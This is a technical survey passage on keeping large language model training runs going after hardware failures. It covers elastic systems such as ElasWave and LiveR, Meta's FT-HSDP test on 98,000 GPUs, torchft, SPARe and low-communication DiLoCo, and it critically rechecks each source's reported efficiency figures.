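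The tests used 96 Ascend chips in 12 servers. After losing one, two or three servers, ElasWave kept at least 89% of the speed that the remaining chips could ideally deliver. When one worker ran slowly instead of failing, ElasWave raised speed from 81% to 91% of normal in the worst case.

The main comparison is less convincing. With three copies of the 34-billion-parameter model and one lost server, ElasWave ran 60% faster than TorchFT, a system that drops an entire copy when any part of it fails. Dropping one of three copies should leave 67% of the original speed, and losing one server in 12 should leave 92%, so ElasWave should have been only 37% faster. TorchFT must therefore have run slower in this test than its design requires. ElasWave's 35% advantage over ReCycle is close to the expected difference. Kang and colleagues describe their system as preliminary and plan larger tests.

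MeCeFO, from Peking University and partners, accepts a less exact calculation. When a node fails, its neighbour in the same pipeline runs the failed node's layers as well as its own. To avoid doubling the neighbour's work and memory use, the software takes shortcuts there. During the backward pass, it skips the attention part of each layer, which relates the tokens of a text to one another. It also discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, and approximates the remaining gradients with smaller matrices. The other copies of the model still compute exact gradients, which dilutes the error.

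Hu and colleagues argue that training tolerates this because gradients are noisy anyway and only the quality of the final model matters. They prove that the method converges as fast as ordinary training, provided that the error in the gradient stays within a certain bound. In their measurements the squared error stayed below 0.6 times the gradient's squared size, which satisfies the assumption but is not small. Under frequent failures, the perplexity of their 7-billion-parameter model, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose slightly, from 14.92 to 15.16. Developers of the largest models may well refuse such a trade. Kang and colleagues, for example, put accuracy and reproducibility first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had little access to large clusters on which machines really fail.

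### Withdrawals that come with a warning

Cloud providers usually give two minutes' notice before they reclaim a machine. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that time to start and connect new processes for the smaller job in the background while the old one is still training. Training then pauses while the machines send each other the pieces of the model that the new layout requires, and resumes afterward. Unlike Oobleck or ReCycle, LiveR can also change the degree of tensor parallelism.

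LiveR saves time by removing the two slow stages of a restart: loading the checkpoint, and connecting and warming up the machines. On 32 GPUs, these stages took 55 and 70 seconds of a 127-second conventional restart, while LiveR paused training for two to six seconds. When the number of GPUs changed every ten minutes for eight hours, training reached 58% efficiency with conventional restarts and 99% with LiveR. With a change every hour, conventional restarts reached 95%, so operators on stable clusters gain little from LiveR.

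If a machine disappears without warning, or before the transfer finishes, LiveR falls back to an ordinary checkpoint. Larger jobs also need more time to prepare. Preparation took less than a minute on 32 GPUs, but the simulator predicts 90 to 150 seconds on 1,024. Liu and colleagues consider that compatible with a two-minute notice, although the upper end is 30 seconds too long. They suggest starting preparation before the notice arrives.

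Amazon sells a form of elastic training. AWS's *Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes jobs that expand onto idle machines and shrink when higher-priority work needs them, without stopping. According to AWS News Feed's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), the software keeps the total batch size constant and adapts the learning rate. AWS also says it trained its Nova models on tens of thousands of accelerators with the related "checkpointless" technology, but that claim is about recovering from faults, not running with fewer machines.

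### Google's slices

The best evidence from a very large run comes from Google, which trains on its own chips, called TPUs. The smallest unit that matters here is a cube of 64 chips in one rack. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that the cubes are connected by optical switches, whose tiny mirrors can change the wiring in milliseconds. A scheduler can therefore combine any free cubes into a "slice", a group of chips that work together on a job, and route around broken ones. Ironwood, the newest generation they cover, has 144 cubes in a pod of 9,216 chips. Four slices of 2,048 chips use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares.

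Google relied on spares of this kind for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) describes "hot standbys" in each pod and recovery from an intact copy of the model in the memory of other machines. Google added elasticity for the next generations. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that the training system spanned several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres and continued automatically with fewer slices after a local failure. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The run continued at about 97% of its normal throughput while the failed slice recovered.

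Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and the rest was split about equally between successful reconfigurations and rare cases in which elasticity failed. Reconfigurations took about 3.3% of the time, or two minutes of every hour, which is consistent with four interruptions of 30 seconds each. Four ten-minute waits would have taken 40 minutes of every hour.

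Jouppi and colleagues report 93% goodput for this run, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The 93% figure counts every computed step as useful, but about 4.5% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or rollbacks that engineers made while investigating problems with the model. Excluding these, the share of useful time is about 89%.

One program controls all the chips in this system and has a complete view of the run. The *Gemini 2.5* report says this made elasticity fairly simple to build. The same program also deals with chips that return wrong numbers. It repeats any suspicious step, compares the results chip by chip and removes a faulty machine from the job within a few minutes.

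### How much of a run the tests removed

Most of these systems have run on a tiny fraction of the machines in a frontier cluster.

| System | Hardware in the tests | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 8 to 32 chips | 1 to 8 chips | 74% to 96% of throughput |
| ElasWave | 96 chips | 8 to 24 chips | at least 89% of the ideal for the chips left |
| MeCeFO | 32 GPUs | Repeated single nodes | 96% of throughput, slightly worse model |
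| LiveR | 32 GPUs | Planned changes in size | Pauses of 2 to 6 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 chips | One slice at a time | About 97% of throughput |

Some difficulties grow with the size of the job. Connecting the machines took far longer at Meta's scale than it does on 96 chips, and a system that changes only a few links has not yet been shown to avoid this delay on thousands of nodes. Other difficulties shrink, because one lost server is a large share of a job with three copies of the model, but with 128 copies the software can spread the extra work so thinly that the layout hardly matters.

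The size of the loss matters more for a partial shutdown than the size of the cluster. In the controlled tests of Chameleon and ElasWave, the largest loss was a quarter of the chips, and speed fell roughly in proportion. Google's 97% figure suggests that a slice held about 3% of the run's chips, though the report gives neither the size of a slice nor the total number of chips. Its account of the training system gives no figure for losing a whole pod or data centre. An order to close one would remove thousands of chips at once, along with any optimizer backups stored only there, so the run might have to reload a checkpoint before continuing with fewer chips.

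## Redundant replicas: continuing while one copy of the model is rebuilt

Chameleon and ElasWave respond to a lost machine by changing the layout of the job. A simpler approach keeps the layout and temporarily drops one replica, a group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. If one chip fails, the rest of its replica stops too, and the other replicas keep training while the software rebuilds the stopped one.

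This works only if each replica can train without the others. Meta's earlier layout did not allow that, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the communication software behind Meta's Llama 4 models. The layout spread a single set of parameters and optimizer records over all the GPUs in the outermost group, so each slice existed only once and losing a machine meant losing part of the model. Meta then switched to hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), which shards the model only within a replica. The replicas exchange gradients once per step and otherwise work separately. In January 2026, Salpekar and colleagues published a fault-tolerant version called FT-HSDP and tested it on 98,000 GPUs.

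### The size and place of a replica

Small replicas are better for surviving failures, because a broken GPU takes fewer healthy ones out of the run. But every replica stores the whole model and all the optimizer's records, so many small replicas use a lot of memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas for a run of about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs in each. To save GPU memory, it keeps part of the optimizer's records in the servers' main memory. A GPU can fetch one gigabyte of these records in about 60 milliseconds.

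The extra copies also serve as backups. In HSDP every replica already holds all the optimizer's slices, so a new replica can copy its state from any healthy one. PHOENIX and ElasWave have to send backups of the slices to other machines.

Meta places each replica inside one data-centre building, or one zone of a building, and spreads the replicas over several buildings. Messages between racks in one zone take 7 times as long as messages between two GPUs in the same rack. Messages between zones take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings 30 times. Tensor partners exchange data many times within a step, so these delays would slow them badly. The gradient exchange happens once per step and can overlap with the backward pass, so the delays affect it much less.

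In that exchange, each GPU communicates only with the GPUs that hold the same slice in the other replicas. With 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, there are 8,192 separate rings of 12 GPUs. When a replica drops out, each ring loses one member and the survivors reconnect in a few seconds. The connections inside the healthy replicas don't change, which avoids the 200 seconds Meta needed to set up NCCL from scratch on 98,000 GPUs.

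### From a dead GPU to the next step

NCCL could not do this because it has the GPUs drive the communication, and GPUs are poorly suited to decisions such as whether to drop a failed GPU or try again. Meta wrote its own gradient exchange, called Fault Tolerant All-Reduce, in which the host servers' CPUs open and close connections, choose the participants and limit how much data is in transit. The GPUs still copy and add the numbers. In benchmarks with 2 to 16 GPUs per ring, its bandwidth ranged from 7% below NCCL's to 3% above it.

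Suppose a GPU in replica 0 fails during step 99 of a run with four replicas. FT-HSDP then goes through these stages:

1. The rest of replica 0 stalls. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 finish their own calculations but can't complete the gradient exchange, because some of their GPUs are waiting for data from replica 0.
2. After 60 seconds a timer expires. A normal step takes about 20 seconds, so the limit leaves room for slow steps. The healthy GPUs cancel the exchange and keep the model in memory.
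3. One GPU in each surviving replica acts as its leader and collects a yes or no from every other GPU in the replica, depending on whether that GPU received its complete gradient sum. If all the answers are yes, the whole replica applies the update. A single no makes the whole replica discard its gradients and repeat the step.
4. The leaders report the number of their next step to a consensus service, a program that gives every leader the same list of replicas. The replicas with the highest step number count as healthy.
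5. The healthy replicas rebuild their rings without replica 0 and continue training.

Databases use a similar vote, called two-phase commit, so that a transaction happens completely or not at all. No GPU changes its parameters before the vote, so a replica that has to repeat the step has nothing to undo.

Each replica votes separately, so the results can differ. A GPU in replica 0 might die after finishing its exchange with replica 1 but before finishing its exchanges with replicas 2 and 3. Replica 1 then moves on to step 100 while replicas 2 and 3 prepare to repeat step 99. Under the rule in stage 4, only replica 1 counts as healthy, and the other two copy its state. Only replica 1 then trains on new data in step 100, so that step uses a much smaller batch. Salpekar and colleagues accept this because a run that tolerates missing replicas can also tolerate one that is briefly behind.

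The consensus service has to answer quickly because every training step depends on it. Before the GPUs were available, Meta tested the software by simulating a 100,000-GPU run on ordinary processors. In an early version, the check for healthy replicas took nine seconds, nearly half the length of a training step. The engineers reduced it to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same delay on the real cluster.

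### How a rebuilt replica rejoins

While the run continues, the software finds a replacement for the broken GPU and restarts all the GPUs in replica 0. They start with random weights and need the current state, which the other replicas update every 20 seconds. A database replica being rebuilt usually loads an old state and replays every change since, and the other replicas may have to slow down so that it can catch up.

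The training state after a step depends only on the state before it and the summed gradient. So a replica that starts from the same parameters as the others and receives the same sum will end up with the same result, even if it trained on no data in that step.

FT-HSDP uses this property as follows. Say the healthy replicas 1, 2 and 3 are about to train step 200. The returning replica reports a lower step number, so it copies the state from the end of step 199 while the others compute their gradients. At the end of the step it contributes a gradient of zero:

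sum = 0 + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

All four replicas receive this sum and apply the same update to the same parameters. From step 201 the returning replica trains on its own data again.

Copying doesn't disturb the healthy replicas much. Their parameters stay fixed until the optimizer runs at the end of the step, so the returning GPUs read a consistent state. The data travels through the servers' main memory over HTTP and stays off the fast network that the GPUs use for training. Each returning GPU needs only its own slice of the data, and the software spreads the requests over the healthy replicas. If copying takes longer than a step, the other replicas have to wait, but Salpekar and colleagues describe this as very rare.

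Ordinary checkpoints still protect against a failure of the whole system. One replica writes the model to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. The software also records at every step how far each replica has read through its training data. Meta's machine-learning engineers required the run to use each batch exactly once, so a returning replica resumes reading where it stopped. A replica that failed much more often than the others would still have data left when they finished, but Meta has not found this to be a serious problem.

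### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta ran the full-scale test once, briefly, on 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings. Twelve replicas, with 8,192 GPUs each, trained one model with several trillion parameters on text and images. While all the replicas were running, FT-HSDP caused no measurable slowdown.

The engineers then killed one replica. The other 11 needed about three minutes to detect the failure, reconfigure and repeat the interrupted step. Afterwards each GPU worked as fast as before, so the run kept 11/12 (92%) of its throughput.

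Salpekar and colleagues had expected a stall of about a minute and a half, for the 60-second timer, a few seconds of reconnecting and the repeated step. They traced the extra time to two causes. The "power smoother" in Meta's servers, which prevents sudden changes in electricity consumption, added 45 seconds when all 98,000 GPUs stopped computing at once. A bug that triggered an unnecessary reconfiguration added another 45. The engineers fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power smoother's delay, but they had not yet been able to rerun the test when they published the paper.

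Training stalled again when the missing replica rejoined. The first step after that took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. Part of the delay came from work that a restarted program can do only after rejoining, such as loading its first batch. The rest arose because a replica that arrives late in a step may not finish copying in time. The other replicas can then either leave it out for one more step or wait for it, and Meta's software waits up to a fixed limit.

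Meta's headline result is that FT-HSDP raises effective training time at this scale from 44% to 80%. If a failure happens every M minutes, a replica needs R minutes for repair, the whole run stalls for s minutes in total and there are K replicas, the calculation is

effective training time = 1 − (s + (R − s)/K) / M

With one failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute repair, a 3-minute stall and 12 replicas, this gives 80%. The paper's formula mistakenly multiplies the seven minutes of reduced operation by 11/18, which would give 68%. The factor should be 11/12, since 11 of the 12 replicas are working then, and that gives the published 80%.

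The three-minute stall is a larger problem, because it assumes that the two fixes work as expected at full scale. The measured stalls were about 3 minutes at the failure and 100 seconds at the return, or 4 minutes 40 seconds in total, which gives about 72%. The table also shows the result for the lower failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which would mean one failure about every 50 minutes on a 100,000-GPU cluster.

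| Recovery method | Failure every 18 minutes | Failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the whole run, 10-minute stop | 44% | 80% |
| FT-HSDP, measured stalls (4 min 40 s) | 72% | 90% |
| FT-HSDP, stalls after the expected fixes (3 min) | 80% | 93% |

FT-HSDP is better in every case, but on a cluster with the lower failure rate it gains 10 to 13 percentage points instead of 28 to 36.

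In the 80% case, the three minutes when all the GPUs stall account for 84% of the lost time, and the missing replica accounts for the other 16%. Using 20 replicas instead of 12 would raise the result only from 80% to 81%. Faster detection would help more, and Meta plans to connect FT-HSDP to the tool that traces which GPU is waiting for which.

The calculation assumes that repairing a replica takes ten minutes, as long as restarting the whole cluster. That is probably cautious, since connecting 8,192 GPUs takes far less time than connecting 98,000. With one failure every 18 minutes, there is about a 40% chance that another replica fails before the first one is back, and the run then continues with ten replicas for a while. The test covered the loss of a single replica, not of a whole building.

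### Training on a changing amount of data

A run with 11 of 12 replicas processes 8% less data in each step, which makes its gradient noisier. The noise level changes whenever a replica leaves or returns. Meta wanted to know whether this harms the finished model.

The engineers could not afford repeated experiments at full scale, so they used 256 GPUs to train several mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The models had 16 experts and used three billion parameters for any one token (the active parameters). The training set contained 500 billion tokens, and the engineers began removing replicas after 200 billion. They varied how often failures happened, how long they lasted, how many replicas disappeared at once and how precisely the GPUs stored numbers.

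The harshest setting removed three replicas at the same time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. If the two outages did not overlap, the run was three replicas short for 73% of the steps.

Salpekar and colleagues also tested three ways of setting the learning rate. One kept the normal schedule. Another reduced the learning rate in proportion to the number of healthy replicas. The third reduced it by the square root:

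η′ = η × √(healthy replicas / all replicas)

With 11 of 12 replicas, the proportional rule lowers the learning rate by 8.3% and the square-root rule lowers it by 4.3%. The square-root rule works because the noise in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. When there are fewer examples the noise grows, and dividing the learning rate by the same factor keeps the random part of each update about the same size.

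Over the full training period, the engineers could not distinguish the interrupted runs from the uninterrupted baseline by the loss or by separate tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. The loss fluctuated after each failure, more with three missing replicas than with one, and then returned to the baseline. The square-root rule reduced these fluctuations and generally did better than the proportional rule, so Salpekar and colleagues recommend it. They think its main benefit may be easier debugging, because real faults stand out more on a smoother loss curve.

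This evidence comes from models with about a thousandth of the parameters of the model in the full-scale run, which was too short to show an effect on quality. Salpekar and colleagues call it questionable whether the results carry over to full scale. But they argue that AI developers routinely choose training settings from small experiments, because almost no one can run several full-size ones for comparison, and that the practice has worked well for Meta before. The comparison also counts progress in tokens processed, so it leaves out the extra hours an interrupted run takes to reach the same point.

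### torchft, the open-source version

Operators outside Meta can use a similar design through torchft, an open-source PyTorch library that Kang and colleagues compared with ElasWave. PyTorch's *torchft* describes a manager program in each replica and a central server, the "lighthouse", which coordinates the run.

According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchft.manager*, each manager sends the lighthouse a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds by default. Before each step the managers request a quorum, the list of replicas that will take part. The lighthouse can answer during the forward pass, so the request adds little time. If the list has changed, the replicas reconnect to match it. A returning replica copies its state from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the exchange, as in FT-HSDP. The software divides the sum by the number of replicas that trained.

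At the end of each step, the GPUs in each replica vote on whether to apply the update. PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)* explains that the vote fails if any GPU reports a problem. The replica then throws the step away.

The operator sets a minimum number of replicas. The lighthouse won't form a quorum with fewer, and each manager also checks the number before allowing an update. If a replica's request for a quorum times out, after 60 seconds by default, the replica crashes and has to restart. If a quorum exists but updates keep failing, the default is to retry without limit. Training therefore makes no progress below the minimum, but it can resume once enough replicas are back. If the whole job fails, the cluster's scheduler still has to relaunch it from a stored checkpoint, according to AMD's guide *Fault tolerance and elastic training*.

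Operators can also set a fixed number of active replicas and keep any others as hot spares. Until a spare is needed, it contributes zeros to the gradient sums but receives the results, which keeps its copy of the model up to date.

PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* calls the lighthouse a single point of failure and advises operators to give it a machine of its own and restart it automatically. Adding a second lighthouse can cause worse trouble, because if some replicas connect to one and some to the other, two groups can form and each train its own version of the model, a failure known as split brain. PyTorch recommends that all replicas use the same lighthouse, and notes that setting the minimum to a majority of the replicas also prevents the problem, as long as the memberships overlap from one step to the next.

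### Tests with deliberate failures

PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* reports the toughest test of torchft. The cloud company Crusoe lent the project 30 servers, each with ten L40S GPUs, which operators normally use to run finished models. Each server held one replica of a model with one billion parameters. The engineers turned off checkpoints and removed replicas by cancelling their jobs in the cluster's scheduler. A script checked every few seconds for missing replicas and relaunched them.

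In the first run, the engineers cancelled one replica every 60 seconds, 1,100 times over 19 hours. That is about 20,000 times the per-server failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The replicas completed 5,145 of 6,249 steps (82.3%) and discarded the rest. The engineers had predicted 83%, because a step took about 11 seconds, so one failure a minute should spoil about one step in six. On average, 29.6 of the 30 replicas took part.

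The second run had 1,015 failures at random intervals of up to 30 seconds, so they often hit replicas that were still starting up. The number of working replicas varied between 1 and 30 and averaged 18.9. Only 268 of the first 888 steps succeeded. The loss still fell, though more slowly, and it jumped when only one replica was working, because the batch was then a thirtieth of its normal size. The test set the minimum at one replica, and a higher minimum would have prevented those jumps.

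PyTorch reports training efficiencies of 81.2% and 13.4% for the two runs, but it doesn't seem to have calculated them the same way. The first is the share of successful steps multiplied by the share of working replicas. The same calculation gives 19% for the second run, which falls to 13.4% only after a further correction for its slower steps. If both runs are compared with the engineers' typical step time of about nine seconds on this cluster, the first did about 67% of the work of an undisturbed run and the second about 11%.

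A run without checkpoints depends on at least one replica staying healthy, because the model exists only in the memory of the working machines. The engineers protected one of the 30 replicas from cancellation so that they could record the results in one place, so the test could not show what happens when every replica fails at some point. The protected replica also guaranteed that the old and new groups of replicas always overlapped, which torchft needs to change membership safely. According to PyTorch's documentation, a majority of replicas should be healthy, and the protected replica probably explains why the run could recover with far fewer.

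AMD's engineers have used the same approach on their own GPUs. In *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on two replicas. When one failed, the other continued alone, and the failed replica later loaded the current state in 0.56 seconds. They refer to a deployment at "hundred-GPU scale", but the test system they describe has 32 GPUs, eight in each of four servers. They write that an operator can run copies of the lighthouse for redundancy. Their own configuration starts only one, and PyTorch's warning about split brains suggests that adding more would need care.

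In July 2026 PyTorch published two larger tests on AMD hardware, in which a separate control program called Monarch restarted failed replicas. The replicas synchronized only every 20 steps, using one of torchft's modes for less frequent communication.

| GPUs | Injected failures | Replicas taking part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 L40S | One every 60 seconds | 29.6 of 30 on average | 82.3% of steps succeeded |
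| 300 L40S | One every 15 seconds on average | 18.9 of 30 on average | 30.2% of steps succeeded |
| 32 MI325X | One | 1 of 2 during the failure | State reloaded in 0.56 seconds |
| 128 MI300 | One every 180 seconds | 8 to 16 of 16 | Loss close to an undisturbed run |
| 256 MI355 | Rate not given | 30 to 32 of 32 | Loss fell from 12 to about 4 |

The 128-GPU run lost up to half its replicas at times and never needed a full restart. Neither Monarch test comes with throughput figures, so the tests show that training can continue under these conditions but not how efficiently.

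All the tests of torchft used small models and replicas of one or a few servers. Restarting a ten-GPU replica takes much less work than restarting one with 8,192 GPUs. The L40S test also used Gloo, a communication library that reconnects in under a second but usually transfers data more slowly than NCCL. The results support the design's logic for handling failures at any moment without corrupting the model. Meta's single experiment is still the main evidence for speed at large scale.

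### Keeping every gradient: SPARe

FT-HSDP and torchft protect the model but not the missing replica's work. Each replica trains on different data, so when one disappears, its gradient is missing from the sum. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to recover that gradient as well.

The traditional remedy is to have several replicas process each share of the data, or shard. With three replicas per shard, the run can lose two of them and still have the gradient, but every step takes three times the work even when nothing has failed. SPARe also assigns each shard to several replicas, but it computes the extra copies only when it needs them.

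In an example with nine replicas and nine shards of data, both numbered 0 to 8, each replica has a stack of three shards in a fixed order. Replica 0 has shards 0, 1 and 3, replica 1 has shards 1, 2 and 4, and so on, wrapping around to 0 after 8.

| Replica | First shard | Second shard | Third shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

When all nine replicas are working, each computes only its first shard, and together they cover all the data. If replica 1 fails, shard 1 is missing. Replica 0 has it in second place, so every replica then computes two shards per step, and the sum uses one copy of each. If replica 2 also fails, no working replica has shard 2 in its first two places, because the second-place copy was on replica 1. Replica 8 has it in third place, so the software moves it up to second, and two shards per replica are enough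 again.

After each failure, a controller checks whether the current number of shards per replica still covers every shard, looks for the smallest number that does, and rearranges the stacks with as few changes as possible. It also has the surviving replicas compute any shard that the failure removed from the step in progress. The run needs a full restart only when every replica that holds a particular shard has failed. In the example, shard 2 is lost only if replicas 1, 2 and 8 all fail.

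SPARe uses the same data in each step no matter how many replicas are missing, so the optimizer receives the same gradient and the learning rate does not have to change.

The arrangement can absorb a surprising number of failures. After k of N replicas have failed, the chance that all r copies of a given shard are gone is about (k/N)^r. There are N shards, so the chance that none has been lost is roughly e^(−N(k/N)^r). Adding this up over all k gives the average number of failures before a restart:

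μ ≈ (Γ(1/r) / r) × N^(1 − 1/r)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 600 replicas, the formula gives about 63 failures with three copies of each shard and 254 with eight. Lee and colleagues give 426 with twenty copies.

The run slows down when replicas are missing. A replica computes whole shards, so if k of N replicas are missing, each of the others has to process at least N/(N − k) shards, rounded up. With 600 replicas, the first failure raises that number from one to two and roughly halves the run's speed. The next 299 failures slow it little further. Averaged over time, the run does between 2 and 2.8 times the work of a run without failures, even with twenty copies of each shard, where the traditional method would need twenty times the work.

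Lee and colleagues tested SPARe only in simulation, for a cluster of 600,000 H100 GPUs on which a failure happens every five minutes and a full restart takes an hour. The failure rate is Llama 3's, scaled up to the larger cluster. The restart time is also an extrapolation, but Meta's measurements make it plausible. Meta found that setting up NCCL took nearly 12 times as long when the number of GPUs grew sixfold, and another sixfold increase would bring that stage alone to about 40 minutes.

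Under these conditions, a run that relied only on checkpoints made almost no progress. The table compares SPARe with the traditional method, each using the number of copies that worked best for it.

| Replicas | Training time with traditional duplication | Training time with SPARe | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.07 | 2.92 | 51.9% |
| 600 | 4.27 | 2.49 | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 2.34 | 39.6% |

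The times are multiples of what a run without failures would take. SPARe takes 40% to 52% less time than duplication, but the cluster delivers only 34% to 43% of the throughput it would have without failures. SPARe worked best with eight or nine copies of each shard, and with two copies it was slower than the traditional method.

The simulation optimistically assumes that the surviving replicas reconnect in a tenth of a second and that training then continues without delay, whereas Meta's real run stalled for three minutes. SPARe does not bring failed replicas back until the next full restart. With 600 replicas and eight copies of each shard, more than 250 replicas, or about 42% of the hardware, would be out of service by then, although most of their GPUs would still work. Lee and colleagues present SPARe as a layer that could sit on top of systems such as FT-HSDP, which repair individual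 replicas.

At the scale of Meta's test, SPARe would be a poor choice on its own. After the first failure, the run would slow to about half its normal speed, barely better than the 44% with plain restarts and well below the 72% to 80% with FT-HSDP. SPARe makes sense only when restarts take much longer than the time between failures.

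## Low-communication training: sites that work alone between synchronizations

FT-HSDP lets a run continue without one of its replicas, but the other replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so they need fast links and all stall when one of them disappears. Low-communication training makes the exchanges less frequent. Several learners each train their own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps and then combine the results. A learner can be anything from a single GPU to an entire data centre.

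The method suits developers who own sites far apart and cannot fit or power all their chips at one site. It also makes the sites less dependent on each other, because every learner holds a complete model and can train for a while without contact. The effect of losing a learner therefore depends on how the others handle the next synchronization.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). They adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each round of DiLoCo has six stages:

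1. All M learners start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each learner trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. H is typically several hundred.
3. Each learner calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The learners average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).
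6. Every learner replaces its parameters with θ_new, keeps its own AdamW records and begins the next round.

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ_old, which gives the plain average of the learners' models. DiLoCo's designers found that the model turns out much better with Nesterov momentum, which adds a running total v of earlier changes:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

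*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) gives the usual settings as an outer learning rate of η = 0.7 and momentum of μ = 0.9. Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00 and three learners move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The decreases are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.94. The outer optimizer lowers it by 0.7 × (0.06 + 0.9 × 0.06), or about 0.08, to 0.92. If the average decrease stayed at 0.06 every round, momentum would build up until each outer step approached 0.42, seven times the average decrease.

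H sets how independent the learners are. With H = 1 and plain gradient descent inside each learner, DiLoCo amounts to ordinary data-parallel training with a large batch. If there is only one round, each learner trains its model to the end and the operator averages the finished models.

### How much bandwidth it saves

An exchange in DiLoCo moves as much data as one gradient exchange in ordinary training, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out. The saving comes from doing it once every H steps. When N sites average their data in a ring, each site has to send

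V = 2 × (N − 1)/N × parameters × bits per parameter

For a model with five billion parameters, 16 bits for each and eight sites, V is 140 gigabits. If a step takes s seconds, the link carries B gigabits per second (Gbps) and the chips idle during the exchange, the share of time they spend computing is

H × s / (H × s + V/B)

The table applies this to steps of one second.

| Link between sites | Duration of one exchange | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 100 steps |
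|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 140 s | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10 Gbps | 14 s | 7% | 88% |
| 100 Gbps | 1.4 s | 42% | 99% |
| 1,000 Gbps | 0.14 s | 88% | 99.9% |

Exchanging data 100 times less often helps as much as making the link 100 times faster. Real systems do somewhat better than the figures in the middle column because they send gradients while the backward pass is still running.

Sending less data also saves money. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites measurements from discounted cloud machines on several continents, where data transfer fees could exceed the price of the machines.

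### The cost in model quality

While the learners work alone, their models drift apart, and averaging them usually gives a worse model than training one model on all the chips together. Longer rounds increase the drift, and adding learners makes it harder to average the models well.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using one GPU per learner and ten billion tokens per run. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

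| Learners | Steps per round (H) | DiLoCo | Synchronous training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 18.65 | 17.53 | 6% |
| 8 | 500 | 22.67 | 17.53 | 29% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 28.17 | 17.53 | 61% |
| 16 | 100 | 19.99 | 17.22 | 16% |

The longest rounds look worse here than they would in a longer run. These runs had about 19,000 steps, so with H = 1,000 the learners combined their work only 19 times. When the eight-learner run with H = 100 continued to 30 billion tokens, its gap shrank from 6% to 4.5%.

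*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer rounds do worse because, as the learners drift apart, the average of their changes agrees less with the update that synchronous training would have made. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a test on a small open-source chatbot project, also ended with a worse model than data-parallel training.

DiLoCo seems to degrade larger models less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo produced a higher loss than data-parallel training at most model sizes, but that the gap narrowed as models grew. The paper checked this trend on models with four and ten billion parameters. No published test comes near the trillions of parameters in Meta's full-scale run.

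Part of the disagreement comes from what each comparison holds constant. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the method mathematically. In that analysis, adding learners always helps if each keeps the same batch size, so that more learners process more data, but it increases noise if the learners divide a fixed total batch. An operator who splits an existing cluster into learners is dividing a fixed batch.

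### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic between sites but leaves the peak as high as before, because every learner sends its whole model at once at the end of a round. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronizing each at a different time within the H steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, for example, the learners exchange one twenty-fourth of the model at every step.

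After sending their changes to a fragment, the learners also keep training for a few steps before they receive the average and apply it. The average is slightly out of date by then, so a learner can blend it with its own latest values. According to *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, streaming cuts bandwidth to between a half and a tenth of what DiLoCo needs. Eager updates, a related variant, extend the overlap between training and communication to a whole round, and each learner corrects the old average with its own newest contribution.

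### Why a lost learner still stops the run

All these versions need every learner to take part in each average. In Streaming DiLoCo, learners keep training while they send their updates, but a learner that needs the average must wait for it, and it cannot arrive if one learner never sent its part. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues explain that learners also cannot simply skip a failed exchange, because they rely on it to bring their models back together.

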